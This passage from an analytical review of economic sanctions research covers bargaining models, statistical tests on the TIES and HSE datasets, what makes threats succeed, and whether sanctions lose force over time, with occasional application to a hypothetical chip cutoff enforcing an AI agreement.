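*A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (Lacy and Niou, 2004) models a sender and a target that each know their own stakes but not the other's, so the sender's threat and the target's refusal each give the other side some information. Its main results are close to those of Morgan and Miers. Sanctions that are likely to succeed do so at the threat stage, and senders mostly impose the ones that are unlikely to work. Senders must still impose these sometimes, because weak targets would ignore the threats of a sender that never acted on a refusal.

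### Expecting the next dispute

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that a target considers future disputes as well as the current one. Conceding to a rival may strengthen it materially and teach it that pressure works. A target that expects frequent conflict with the sender will therefore endure more pain before conceding than one that expects little conflict, which has less to fear from giving way and can focus on the immediate costs.

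The same expectation makes senders more willing to use sanctions. A government that sees the target as a rival will accept a deadlock that hurts them both if it hurts the rival slightly more. It will threaten a friend only when the cutoff would hurt the friend a lot and itself very little. Drezner therefore expects sanctions between adversaries to be common, expensive and unproductive, and sanctions between allies to be rare but productive. Even when a cutoff would hurt an adversary far more than it hurts the sender, he expects only moderate concessions.

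Drezner opens his book with two cases. UN sanctions after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait cost Iraq about half its prewar output, but it refused to withdraw. A year later the United States held up $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused a freeze and lost the 1992 election, partly because of the dispute, and his successor accepted the American terms. The cases fit Drezner's argument, but the demand on Iraq was also much larger, since it had to give up a country it had just conquered while Israel had to stop building some housing.

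The statistical evidence is mixed. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reported strong support from tests on past cases, but Walentek and colleagues point out that its data covered only imposed sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi's results go the other way. Using similarity of alliances as a measure of friendship, they found that imposed sanctions worked less often between friendly states. This could be because friends willing to concede do so at the threat stage, leaving only stubborn ones to be sanctioned. But threats should then have worked better between friends, and Morgan and Kobayashi found no sign that they did.

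Drezner's reasoning is still hard to dismiss for the disputes an AI agreement might produce. A government that scaled back its AI development because its main military rival threatened to cut off its chip supply would have both of the worries he describes, since the concession would weaken it and invite further threats.

### A test of six predictions

Two decades later, Morgan and Kobayashi derived six predictions from the formulas in Morgan's game and tested them on the 625 threats, 491 failed threats and 285 imposed sanctions whose success rates appear in the previous section. They chose predictions that follow only if the two governments base their decisions on each other's costs and stakes.

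Morgan and Kobayashi measured costs using the TIES coders' ratings of the expected cost to each side. The ratings were minor, major or severe, and they treated major and severe as high. They judged how much an issue mattered to each side by the type of demand, and assumed that it mattered a great deal to the sender in the three kinds of security dispute described earlier.

In the table, a positive number means the factor made the outcome more likely, and a negative number means less likely. An asterisk marks estimates that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the factor had no effect. The last column adds controls for trade, alliances and democracy. In the two rows on threats, it also controls for how clear the demand was.

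| Prediction | Expected sign | Basic estimate | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats work less often when sanctions would cost the sender more | − | −0.685* | −0.607 |
| Threats work more often when the issue matters more to the sender | + | −0.489* | −0.584* |
| Senders impose sanctions less often when these would cost the target more | − | +0.287 | +0.517* |
| Senders impose sanctions more often when the issue matters more to the target | + | +0.110 | −0.033 |
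| Imposed sanctions work more often when they cost the sender more | + | +0.129 | −0.477 |
| Imposed sanctions work less often when the issue matters more to the sender | − | +0.228 | −0.549 |

The basic test clearly supported only the prediction that threats succeed less often when the sender expects a higher cost. Outside the security disputes, a higher expected cost lowered the estimated success rate from about 23 percent to about 8 percent. Adding the controls reduced the sample from 625 threats to 434. The estimate hardly changed but was no longer statistically significant.

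Contrary to two predictions, threats worked less often on the issues that were supposed to matter most to the sender, and senders were more likely to impose sanctions when the target had more to lose. In the basic estimates, the chance that a sender followed through was about 66 percent when the expected cost to the target was high and 55 percent when it was minor. The other results in the table are too uncertain to confirm or refute the predictions.

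Morgan and Kobayashi then varied the test by dropping trade disputes, counting settlements as successes, and modelling how disputes reach each stage. For threats, this modelling used data on every pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2005, about 847,000 observations. The prediction that imposed sanctions work less often when the sender cares more about the issue gained marginal support in some versions. The prediction that they work more often when they cost the sender more did worse, and in one version the data significantly contradicted it.

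Baldwin and others have argued that costly sanctions signal resolve better than cheap ones, because a bluffing government would not accept the expense. This theory also implies that imposed sanctions should work better when they cost the sender more, but Morgan and Kobayashi found no evidence that they do.

They concluded that the causal mechanisms the theory assumes "simply are not the ones at work in the real world", rather than blaming the data. They suspected that the peculiar kind of target Morgan and Miers left out may be common, because sanctions mostly impose a one-time cost of adjustment, and a government that has already adjusted gains little by conceding.

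### Could crude measures explain the failure?

Other predictions of the bargaining approach hold. Targets give in more often when they expect sanctions to cost them more, and many do so before sanctions begin. But these results would follow from almost any theory in which governments dislike economic losses. Evidence that threats work by reducing doubt is much scarcer. In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) found robust support for the idea that threats succeed because the target depends on the sender, and none for the idea that they succeed by informing the target. Walentek and colleagues' finding that threats worked about as well against distant states as against allies is also evidence against the information explanation, because allies should have less doubt about each other's intentions.

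Still, Morgan and Kobayashi's conclusion is stronger than their data support, partly because so few of their cases involved a high cost to the sender. Walentek and colleagues report an average expected cost to the sender of 1.056 on the TIES scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe), so the coders expected more than a minor cost in only about one case in twenty. At that rate, about 15 of Morgan and Kobayashi's 285 imposed sanctions would have had more than a minor cost to the sender. The basic estimate for those cases is so imprecise that their true success rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 59 percent, compared with 31 percent for low-cost sanctions on ordinary issues. In the worked example, tripling the sender's cost raised the success rate of imposed sanctions from 17 to 41 percent. With so few higher-cost cases, the test could easily miss a difference of that size.

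Morgan and Kobayashi measured how much an issue matters by the type of demand. They counted six types as vital to the target, including all three they counted as vital to the sender, so any issue vital to the sender was also counted as vital to the target. The estimated effect of the sender's stake may therefore reflect the target's determination to resist. This could explain why threats seemed to work worse on issues important to the sender, where Morgan and Miers would expect them to work better.

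Poor measurement is less likely to explain why senders imposed sanctions more often on targets that had more to lose, because random coding errors usually push an estimate towards zero and rarely reverse its sign. The opposite prediction assumes that the share of weak targets stays the same as sanctions become more painful, but more painful sanctions should turn some tough targets into weak ones. In the game, a sender imposes sanctions only if enough targets are weak. In the worked example, where sanctions cost the sender 6, at least 41 percent must be weak. Raising the target's cost could lift the share of weak targets above that threshold and so make sanctions more likely.

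The prediction also depends heavily on how Morgan and Miers set up their game. In the game Hovi and colleagues designed, a determined sender chooses harsh sanctions because it expects them to make the target give in. If so, senders should be more willing to follow through against a target that would suffer badly, and Morgan and Kobayashi found that they are.

Most bargaining theories, including those without this game's peculiarities, predict that threats work less well when carrying them out would cost the sender more. The estimates were also in the predicted direction in every version of the test that Morgan and Kobayashi describe in detail. The prediction is a reasonable working assumption for a government that plans to threaten a cutoff, but the evidence is thin. If threats that would be costly to the sender were as rare among the 625 threats as such cases are in TIES as a whole, the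 basic estimate rests on about 34 of them, of which perhaps three worked.

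## What makes a threat more likely to work?

Walentek and colleagues compared three explanations for why targets give in to threats. The coercive hypothesis is that the target fears the cost of the cutoff. The informational hypothesis is that the target learns from the threat that the sender is serious, which should be easier when the two states know each other well. The public commitment hypothesis is that democratic leaders lose support at home if they make empty threats, so targets believe them more readily. Researchers can rarely tell from a single case which explanation applies. When the United States threatened to withhold loan guarantees from Israel, Israel stood to lose $10 billion, knew its ally well, and may have thought that President Bush would lose support at home if he backed down.

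Walentek and colleagues tested the hypotheses on TIES cases that ended without sanctions. Only the expected cost to the target had a clear effect.

### The cost to the target

The TIES coders rated each threat's expected cost from news reports about the threat. In 280 threat-only cases, each step up the scale, from minor to major or from major to severe, multiplied the odds of success by 5.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a threat with a 30 percent chance of working at minor cost would have a 72 percent chance at major cost. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.9 to 11.8, and it fell to 3.9 when Walentek and colleagues replaced the target's democracy score in the model with the sender's.

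The choice of cases probably also inflates the odds ratio, because a threat-only sample leaves out failed threats that senders carried out. By Morgan and Kobayashi's estimates, this omission removes 66 percent of high-cost failures but only 55 percent of other failures. If senders behaved the same way in these cases, the odds ratio for all threats would be about 4.4, which is still large.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, avoid this problem by counting every threat that led to sanctions as a failure. To find results that don't depend on a researcher's choice of controls, they ran 262,143 regressions, one for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success. Among 664 threats made between 1971 and 2000, a major or severe expected cost to the target raised the chance of success almost regardless of which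 other factors they included.

Both studies rely on the coders' ratings, which exist for only 863 of the 1,412 cases. Journalists also have more reason to write about the damage from a cutoff when they expect the sender to go through with it. A high rating may therefore partly measure how credible the threat looked at the time.

Trade statistics do not have this flaw, but they give less consistent results. In 223 threat-only cases, Walentek and colleagues found that a target's odds of conceding were about 24 percent higher if it did 10 percentage points more of its trade with the sender. In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, Whang, McLean and Kuberski also found that dependence makes targets more likely to yield, using a statistical model of bargaining in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do next. But Bapat and colleagues found no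 clear effect of trade dependence on whether threats work, although it did seem to help imposed sanctions succeed. They call the difference a puzzle.

Trade totals may predict poorly because they don't show how easily the target could replace what it would lose. Two countries that sell each other cars both have car industries, so each could manage without the other's models and a cutoff would hurt them about equally. A country that imports all its oil from the sender may have no oil industry of its own, in which case the harm depends on whether another country will sell it oil. Senders seem to take this into account. In *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, Peksen and Peterson (2016) studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2005, measuring the target's alternative markets by the combined economic capabilities of its allies. They found that the United States was less likely to use sanctions when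 these alternatives were larger. The recorded cases therefore lean towards targets that would have had trouble replacing the lost trade.

### The form of the threat and the issue at stake

Bapat and colleagues also tested their 18 factors on the 510 cases of imposed sanctions. Apart from the importance of the issue, the table lists the factors that had a consistent effect at one or both stages. Strong effects were statistically significant in nearly every regression, while weak effects were significant in about half but nearly always in the same direction.

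| Factor | Effect on threats | Effect on imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Major or severe cost to the target | Strong, positive | Strong, positive |
| Action through an international institution | Strong, positive | Strong, positive |
| Sender also offers aid or trade concessions | Weak, positive | Unclear |
| The United States is the sender | Weak, positive | Unclear |
| Target is a democracy | Weak, negative | Unclear |
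| Cutoff restricts exports to the target | Weak, negative | Unclear |
| Cutoff ends aid or freezes assets | Weak, negative | Weak, positive |
| Dispute covers several issues | Weak, negative | Weak, positive |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | Unclear | Weak, positive |

The result for export restrictions is discouraging for a threat to withhold chips, since that would be an export restriction. Bapat and colleagues do not explain the result. A target may be able to find another supplier, or it may expect exporters in the sender country to lobby against losing their sales.

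Inducements seem to help at the threat stage but show no clear effect later. Bapat and colleagues suggest this is because any target that refuses a threat accompanied by an offer is probably hard to coerce. The same reasoning could apply to other factors that help threats and then seem to stop working.

The importance of the issue also had a strong effect on threats, which probably succeed less often on salient issues, including territory, military conduct and weapons proliferation. Bapat and colleagues write that threats succeed more often on these issues, but this is probably a slip. Salient issues reduced success when they analysed threats and imposed sanctions together, and imposed sanctions alone showed no clear pattern, so the negative effect must come from the threats. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg 2008), a doctoral dissertation that also uses TIES, found a gap in the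 same direction. Threats succeeded in 14 of 70 cases that touched on the target's security or survival (20 percent) and in 78 of the other 205 (38 percent).

### Clear demands

A target that does not know what the sender wants may be unable to comply even if it is willing. Kleinberg tested whether clear threats work better, using 275 threats that 30 senders made against 72 targets from 1971 to 2000. She counted a threat as clear if the sender listed all the conduct the target had to change and named sanctions as a possible response. Only about 30 percent of threats met this standard. With other factors held at typical values, the predicted chance of success was 44 percent for a clear threat and 29 percent for a vague one.

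Most of that gain seems to come from compromises. Kleinberg also separated the 61 cases in which the target gave in, wholly or partly, from the 31 that ended in a negotiated settlement. Clear threats led to settlements significantly more often, but the increase in concessions was small enough to be due to chance. A sender that would accept a compromise can therefore expect more from a clear threat than one that needs full compliance.

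A government also cannot assume that it would gain 15 percentage points by rewording a vague threat, because senders that mean to act may find it easier to be precise. Kleinberg gives an example from the political scientist John Odell, who compared American trade threats against Brazil and the European Community in the mid-1980s. Washington named the European industries it would hit and set very tight deadlines. It was vaguer towards Brazil, naming no industries and giving no figure for the harm it claimed, because sanctions on Brazil faced more opposition at home. Brazil noticed the weakness and took a tough line. A more precise threat might have helped, but Washington lacked the support to follow through.

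### The sender's record

Kleinberg mainly studied reputation, scoring each sender from 0 to 1 on how consistently it had carried out threats against targets that defied it, across all targets and issues. Raising the score one standard deviation, from the average of 0.69 to 0.86, raised the predicted chance of success from 29 to 38 percent. A better record was associated with more settlements and more outright concessions.

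Comparing senders in this way can't rule out that some lasting feature of a country, such as a government that can act quickly, makes it both more consistent and more persuasive. Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, avoided this problem by studying one sender over time. He tested whether the success of American threats from 1971 to 2000 depended on how the United States had recently treated other targets that resisted. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

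Backing down may not be what makes a government's threats less convincing, because both may have the same cause. When a president and Congress disagree about foreign policy, for example, the United States may both drop more threats and make less convincing ones. Some of the dropped threats may also be ones that a single official made and the government never adopted.

Walentek and colleagues measured reputation differently, averaging the coders' ratings of how committed a sender had been to its earlier threats and sanctions. One step up this three-point scale doubled the odds that a threat would succeed. The agreement between the three studies is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because all three use TIES and the United States made more than half of the threats even in Kleinberg's sample.

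Kleinberg's example of a damaging record is the American dispute with China over human rights. The United States had given China normal tariff treatment since 1980 but had to renew it every year. After China crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, American politicians repeatedly threatened to end this treatment unless human rights improved. American companies lobbied against ending it, and the United States-China Business Council estimated that doing so could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. China refused to yield, and the United States never carried out the threat. In 1994 President Clinton announced that he would no longer attach human rights conditions to renewal.

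### Why cheap sanctions reveal little

Whang, McLean and Kuberski found no sign that threats work even partly by revealing a sender's resolve, although they should if targets care about resolve. This may be because senders give up almost nothing by talking about sanctions. Bluffers and serious senders can issue the same threat, so a target learns little from hearing it.

Imposing sanctions should reveal more about a sender's resolve than threatening them, but Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, found that even imposed sanctions rarely change the target's opinion of the sender. They estimated a signalling game, a model in which one side tries to infer the other's resolve from its actions. Their estimates imply that targets change their minds much less often after sanctions than after a military challenge. Whang and Kim attribute this to the low cost of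 sanctions, which lets even a half-hearted sender impose them.

A numerical example shows why the cost to the sender matters. Suppose a target sees a 50 percent chance that the sender is resolute, meaning that it would keep sanctions in place until the target conceded. A resolute sender always carries out its threat, so a sender that backs down proves that it is irresolute. If sanctions cost the sender little, an irresolute sender might impose them 80 percent of the time to avoid embarrassment, then drop them. In that case, the arrival of sanctions raises the target's estimate that the sender is resolute only from 50 to 56 percent. If sanctions cost so much that an irresolute sender would impose them just 20 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 83 percent.

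The example may explain why Peterson found stronger evidence for the harm from backing down than for the benefit of following through. Carrying out a threat that costs the sender little is weak evidence of resolve, but failing to carry out even that threat strongly suggests a lack of it. A cutoff that was expensive for the sender could be a better signal than the sanctions in these data, although Morgan and Kobayashi's few expensive cases did not support this.

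### Coalitions and institutions

A coalition can cut off more of the target's trade than one country can, and leaves the target fewer places to find replacements. But each member has a reason to let the others bear the cost while its own firms keep selling. The members may also take a long time to reach an agreement, and then agree only on weak sanctions. Scholars who used HSE often found that sanctions by a single country did better.

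In the TIES data, by contrast, Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, found that multilateral sanctions were more likely than unilateral ones to change the target's policy. They then tested several explanations for the older pattern and supported one based on a spatial model, which represents each government's preferred outcome as a point, with a dimension for every issue in dispute. Coalition members may want much the same thing on a single issue, but when there are several issues, the target may be able to satisfy some members and not others. Bapat and Morgan found that the advantage of acting together depends on the number of issues and on whether an international institution is involved.

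The 2013 study by Bapat and colleagues suggests that institutions are the part of multilateral sanctions that matters. Once the study accounted for institutions and the other factors, having more than one sender had no clear effect on either threats or imposed sanctions. Drury had similarly found in the HSE data that multilateral sanctions did better only with the support of an international organization. Institutions may help because a member that stops cooperating also breaks a commitment to the others, and because a government can cite its obligations when its exporters complain.

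Coalitions may also help, perhaps mainly, by raising the cost to the target. Walentek and colleagues ran regressions on threat-only cases. When they used the coders' ratings of that cost, threats by several states were no more successful than threats by one. When they used the target's trade with the sender instead, the odds of success were 3.7 times higher for threats by several states. The coders could allow for the damage a whole coalition would do, but a bilateral trade figure leaves out the other members. The two regressions use somewhat different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

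Kleinberg found no benefit from institutions at the threat stage. With other factors held constant, the odds of success in her sample were about 73 percent lower for threats by three or more states through an institution than for other threats. That estimate was only marginally significant, and not significant at all once she accounted for the American role, although its size hardly changed. Institutional threats made up only about a tenth of her cases, partly because she left out 40 cases in which the European Union or its predecessors were the sender or the target. Bapat and colleagues kept the EU's own threats. Some of the institutional advantage they found may therefore come from the EU, whose members share a trade policy and cannot easily undercut one another on tariffs. An institution with weaker control over its members might not do as well. A contribution from the EU would be hard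 to reconcile with Weber's argument that targets doubt EU threats, though her cases mostly come from a later period.

### Allies and democracies

Neither the informational nor the public commitment hypothesis is well supported when the outcome is simply whether a threat succeeds. In the threat-only cases, each additional step between sender and target in the alliance network lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each additional point on the sender's democracy score raised the odds by about 8 percent, which would more than double them from the bottom of the scale to the top. But this estimate is also compatible with no effect, partly because few of the senders were autocracies. In Kleinberg's sample, 88 percent of senders were democracies, and she found no effect of democracy or of the number of domestic actors who could block a policy.

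Closeness and democracy matter more for how threats compare with imposed sanctions. As described earlier, threats did better than imposed sanctions when the two states were direct allies or the sender was a democracy. In the bargaining models, this happens because a target that understands the sender's intentions yields early if it yields at all. Walentek and colleagues say another possible reason is that allied diplomats can convey in private how serious their governments are. Economic ties could have a similar effect. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on American foreign aid, cites political scientist James Morrow's argument that such ties give states more ways to send costly signals that the other side can observe.

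Bapat and colleagues found that neither alliance nor long-standing rivalry had a clear effect on whether threats succeed. Drezner argues that adversaries resist economic pressure more stubbornly than allies, which implies that both should matter. But a yes-or-no variable for rivalry is a crude test of his argument, since some rivals expect much more conflict than others.

### Severe costs and powerful targets

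Cost to the target is the factor with the best evidence, but hardly any of that evidence comes from cases with severe costs. The average and spread of Walentek and colleagues' ratings imply that coders expected a minor cost in 678 of the 863 rated cases, a major cost in 158 and a severe cost in only 27. If the 280 threat-only cases had the same mix, about nine involved a severe cost. The regression assumes that moving from major to severe cost helps as much as moving from minor to major, and nine cases are too few to check this.

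Any forecast for a severe cutoff therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Morgan and Kobayashi's 11 percent success rate for threats in security disputes is a natural starting point, and most of their cases probably involved minor costs to the target. Multiplying the odds by 5.9 twice raises 11 percent to 81 percent. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives 51 and 94 percent, and none of these figures corrects for the missing failures. A forecaster who thinks that a government won't give up a vital interest, whatever the economic cost, could reasonably stay near 11 percent, and the data could not rule that out. UN sanctions, for example, cost Iraq half its output without getting it out of Kuwait, but a threat-only sample leaves out that case because the sanctions were imposed.

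There is even less evidence on great powers. None of these regressions treats them as a separate group of targets, and two of the studies measure a target's power only relative to the sender's. Bapat and colleagues found no clear effect of relative power. Kleinberg found that the predicted chance of a threat succeeding fell from 29 to 18 percent when the sender had a large military advantage. She suggests that a target may see an economic threat from a much stronger state as a sign that the sender is unwilling to do more. Many of the evenly matched pairs in her data were probably rich democracies in trade disputes, so her finding does not show that great powers are easy targets.

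Great powers have large economies and many trading partners, so a single sender can rarely do them severe damage. Even if one in ten of the 27 severe cases targeted a great power, that would be only about three cases in sixty years of data. Known threats against great powers include a partial success, when Washington used a trade agreement to restrain Gorbachev in Lithuania, and a clear failure over China's tariff status. Neither involved withholding a good that the target considered essential to its military future.

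## Do sanctions lose force as they last?

The studies described so far rate the cost of a cutoff once, as minor, major or severe. But the damage changes while a cutoff is in force. Firms find other suppliers, governments ration what they have, and a shortage that closes factories in the first year may be a nuisance by the third. If this happens often, a sender has limited time to win a concession.

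### When successes come

Most recorded cases are short. In TIES, 49.4 percent of cases end within a year, 75 percent within 2.7 years and 95 percent within 8.92 years. The mean is 2.43 years, against 6.4 years in HSE. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that TIES includes threats and trade disputes, while HSE focuses on high-profile cases. Embargoes as long as the American one on Cuba, which began in the early 1960s, are rare.

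The TIES figures probably understate how long imposed sanctions last. They leave out cases that were still running or whose end the coders could not date, and they include disputes that ended at the threat stage, before any sanction took effect. The 41 cases with a known end that lasted longer than 8.92 years make up the longest 5 percent, so the percentages must cover only about 820 of the 1,412 cases.

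HSE is more useful for the timing of successes. *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012), a working paper on Iran, uses it to compare the length of successful and failed sanctions since 1945. It finds that 55 percent of the successes came within two years, while only 23 percent of the failures were that short.

These shares are easy to misread because a sanction that works normally ends when it works, so a short duration is partly a result of success. A fairer measure is the share of sanctions still in force at the start of a given year that succeed during that year. The last column of the table estimates this roughly, assuming that 34 percent of the sanctions succeeded and that they lasted 6.4 years on average, the figures for HSE as a whole.

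| Time in force | Share of failures | Share of successes | Approximate chance of success per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 17% | 41% | 14% |
| 1 to 2 years | 6% | 14% | 6% |
| More than 2 years | 77% | 46% | 3% |

The yearly chance that a sanction succeeds falls by more than half after the first year and roughly halves again after the second. But almost half of the successes came after the second year, because so many sanctions were still in force.

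The TIES data suggest an even shorter window. *Ending Economic Coercion* (Krustev and Morgan 2011) used them to study what ends cases, and Morgan and Kobayashi cite its results as evidence that targets that give in to imposed sanctions do so within months. Krustev and Morgan also found that bargaining between sender and target matters most at first in ending a case, and that changes in who governs either country matter more the longer the case goes on.

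### Does duration itself matter?

Many statistical studies include a sanction's length as a possible cause of its success. A meta-analysis pools these studies to estimate a single overall effect. It can also check for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. An imprecise study reaches significance only if its estimate is large. If the least precise studies consistently report the largest effects, there are probably other imprecise studies with small effects that were never published.

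Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues (2021), in *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?*, pooled 36 studies. The simple averages were consistent with the usual view that longer sanctions are less successful, but the effect of duration was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias.

Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, extended that work to 37 studies, 15 of them on duration, and allowed for differences in data and method. The average published coefficient for duration was −0.440. Their corrected estimate was −0.012, which is statistically significant but less than a thirtieth as large. This estimate has no exact unit because it combines coefficients from several kinds of model. If we read it as the yearly change in the logarithm of the odds of success,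 ten more years would lower a 34 percent chance of success to about 31 percent.

Demena and van Bergeijk's conclusion that sanctions need to be swift and unexpected to have their full effect goes beyond their evidence. They pooled no estimates of how much a sanction surprised its target, and a sender can't choose in advance how long a target will resist. About 84 percent of the duration estimates come from HSE data, in which successful sanctions are short partly because they succeeded, and meta-analysis cannot remove a flaw that the original studies share.

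### Adaptation or selection?

There are two main explanations for why successes become rarer. One is that targets adapt, so a government that might have conceded in the first year feels less pressure in the third. The other is a selection effect, in which the governments most willing to concede do so early, leaving more resistant ones under sanctions even though no government has become more resistant.

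Selection alone can make the rate at which targets give in fall steeply. Suppose a sender sanctions 100 governments and keeps the pressure on each one constant. Of these, 40 have a 50 percent chance of giving in each year, and the other 60 have a 2 percent chance. In the first year, 21 percent of the targets give in. Among those that remain, the rate is 14 percent in the second year, 9 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth.

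Hovi and colleagues argue that targets give in to imposed sanctions only after correcting a misjudgment. This implies a similar pattern, because a target should discover most such mistakes soon after the sanctions begin. The targets still resisting after several years would then mostly be those that understood the cost from the start and accepted it.

The distinction matters to a sender considering whether to tighten an old cutoff. Closing the routes the target uses could restore the pressure if the target has adapted, but tightening will probably fail if the target was always resolute, unless the new measures are much harsher than the old ones.

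A study could separate adaptation from selection by tracking the cost to each target every year. If adaptation is responsible, concessions should become rarer only where the cost has fallen. TIES does not allow this test, because its coders rated the cost once before imposition and once after. A researcher could also compare sanctions on goods that are easy to replace with sanctions on goods that are hard to replace. Selection should make successes rarer over time for both, while adaptation should do so mainly for easily replaced goods.

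Another approach is to study governments that have been targeted several times. A statistical model can estimate how stubborn each government tends to be across its disputes, then test whether its chance of conceding still falls as a given dispute goes on. This works only if a government is about equally stubborn each time, which is doubtful when one dispute is over tariffs and the next is over territory.

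Krustev and Morgan's results don't settle whether sanctions lose force over time, because bargaining factors would lose influence both if targets had already borne the costs and if the targets that cared most about costs had already conceded. The best evidence for adaptation comes from economists who tracked trade and output in the same countries before and after sanctions. Early concessions by other targets can't explain a recovery within one country, but a recovery doesn't prove that the government became less willing to concede.

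### How a target adapts

A target can begin adapting before a cutoff starts. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, a literature survey by Djankov and Su (2024), reports Sylvanus Afesorgbor's finding that imposed sanctions reduce trade between sender and target, while threats increase it because firms stockpile goods. How much a stockpile helps depends on the good. Oil is used up when burned, but chips, including those already installed in data centres, keep working for years. A long public warning before a chip cutoff would therefore give the target time to reduce its effect.

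The stockpile gives the country time to find new trading partners. Djankov and Su describe a study by Jamal Haidar of Iranian firms that exported goods other than oil between 2006 and 2011. After sanctions in 2008, the exporters redirected two-thirds of these exports to countries that had not imposed sanctions, and total exports rose. But redirecting sales is often easier than replacing purchases. A country can usually find someone to buy its carpets or petrochemicals at a lower price, but it may find that nobody else makes a specialized machine it needs.

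Goods from the sender can also arrive through a third country. Work by Matthieu Crozet and others, which Djankov and Su cite, found that sanctions on Iran and Russia at first reduced the sanctioning countries' exports, but that exports recovered significantly within two years. Companies with experience in sanctioned countries shipped through neighbouring countries. Money can also move indirectly. When Germany imposed financial sanctions on 20 countries, its direct financial flows with them collapsed, but its flows with their main trading partners outside the European Union increased.

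The target's government can ration scarce goods, give the army or favoured industries priority, and leave ordinary consumers to bear the shortage. Hovi and colleagues note that political leaders can often pass on the costs this way. Total losses may then stay high while the people who decide whether to concede hardly notice them.

The slowest step is to produce the missing goods at home. Dizaji and van Bergeijk explain its effects with a standard model of trade, in which a country that trades freely concentrates on what it makes best and imports the rest. A complete cutoff hurts most on the day it begins, because the country is still producing for export and has too much of one good and too little of another. As it moves workers and capital into the goods it used to import, living standards partly recover.

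This shift also makes conceding less attractive. If the sender lifted the cutoff, the country would have to reorganize its economy a second time to benefit fully from trade. Some of the new producers could not compete with imports, so they would have reason to lobby against a settlement. The government may also want to protect them, especially if it sees dependence on a rival as dangerous.

Studies disagree about whether the costs of sanctions fade. Djankov and Su cite an estimate by Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier that multilateral sanctions lower annual growth in output per person by more than two percentage points, with effects that last ten years and leave the economy about 25 percent smaller. Two other studies in Djankov and Su's survey found no long-run effect on growth or output. One of them, covering more than a thousand sanctions from 1950 to 2019, estimated the immediate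 loss at 0.39 percent of output per person. Many of those sanctions were narrow, which could explain part of the gap. Countries under multilateral sanctions are also often at war or in political crisis, which would lower growth anyway and make the larger estimate too high.

### Paying once or every year

Morgan and Kobayashi argue that the real cost of a sanction is the cost of adjusting to it. A sanction is a law that restricts what firms may do, and firms respond as they would to a new tax or a natural disaster that breaks a supply chain. Some find other customers, some change their line of business and some close. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that firms mostly pay this adjustment cost once, within a fairly short period. They therefore object to the common practice of measuring a cutoff by the trade it stops. If a sender cancels $3 million of annual trade, the target does not lose $3 million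 every year until the sanctions end.

For example, a target might value its disputed policy at 3 a year and look five years ahead, so that the policy is worth 15 to it. One cutoff costs the target 5 every year. Another costs 20 in the first year and nothing afterwards. A third fades gradually, costing 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1. The table gives the target's net gain from conceding at each point, which is the future cost it would avoid minus the future value of the policy it would give up.

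| Type of cutoff | Total cost | Gain from conceding before it begins | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost every year | 25 | +10 | +8 | +6 |
| Gradually fading cost | 20 | +5 | −2 | −5 |
| Whole cost in the first year | 20 | +5 | −12 | −9 |

A target that fully believed the threat would concede to any of the three. After a year, it would still concede to the first but not to the others, because it would already have paid at least half of their cost and couldn't recover it by conceding. The cost of switching trade back to the sender would make conceding even less attractive.

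The same point holds in Morgan and Miers's game, where yielding to imposed sanctions costs the target a fraction a of their full cost D, and standing firm costs it D minus the value of the issue, t. It will therefore yield only if

a < 1 − t/D

In the earlier example, t was 3 and D was 8, so the target yields to imposed sanctions if it would bear less than 62.5 percent of the full cost before getting relief. The example assumed 25 percent. If most of the damage came early and the fraction were 75 percent, the target would concede to a threat it was sure the sender would carry out but would resist once the sanctions had started. At 100 percent, no target would yield to imposed sanctions.

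That last result can't hold everywhere, since 93 of the 285 imposed sanctions in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample succeeded. They suggest that some targets hold out at first to see whether the sender will enforce the law, since a ban costs little if nobody investigates violations. Once enforcement proves serious, a target that has not yet paid most of the adjustment cost may back down, which would explain why concessions come within months. This explanation fits the facts, but Morgan and Kobayashi proposed it after their tests of the bargaining model had failed, and they did not test it.

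A cutoff also imposes a yearly cost on the target, on top of the initial one, if the sender keeps enforcing it. As the sender closes smuggling routes, the target has to keep paying for new ones, and third-country dealers who risk prosecution will charge more for every shipment.

### The model of Iran

Dizaji and van Bergeijk applied their theory to the boycott of Iranian oil by the United States and the European Union. Over the previous four years, the oil industry had averaged 83 percent of Iran's exports, 34 percent of government revenue and 24 percent of the economy. They treated the boycott as a fall in oil income per person and estimated its effects.

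Dizaji and van Bergeijk used vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables in the model. A researcher can then simulate a sudden fall in one variable and trace its effect on the others year by year. They estimated 20 small models and a larger one from annual data for 1961 to 2008. The models included imports, government spending, investment and income. The political variable was Polity, a score that places a country's institutions between autocracy and democracy.

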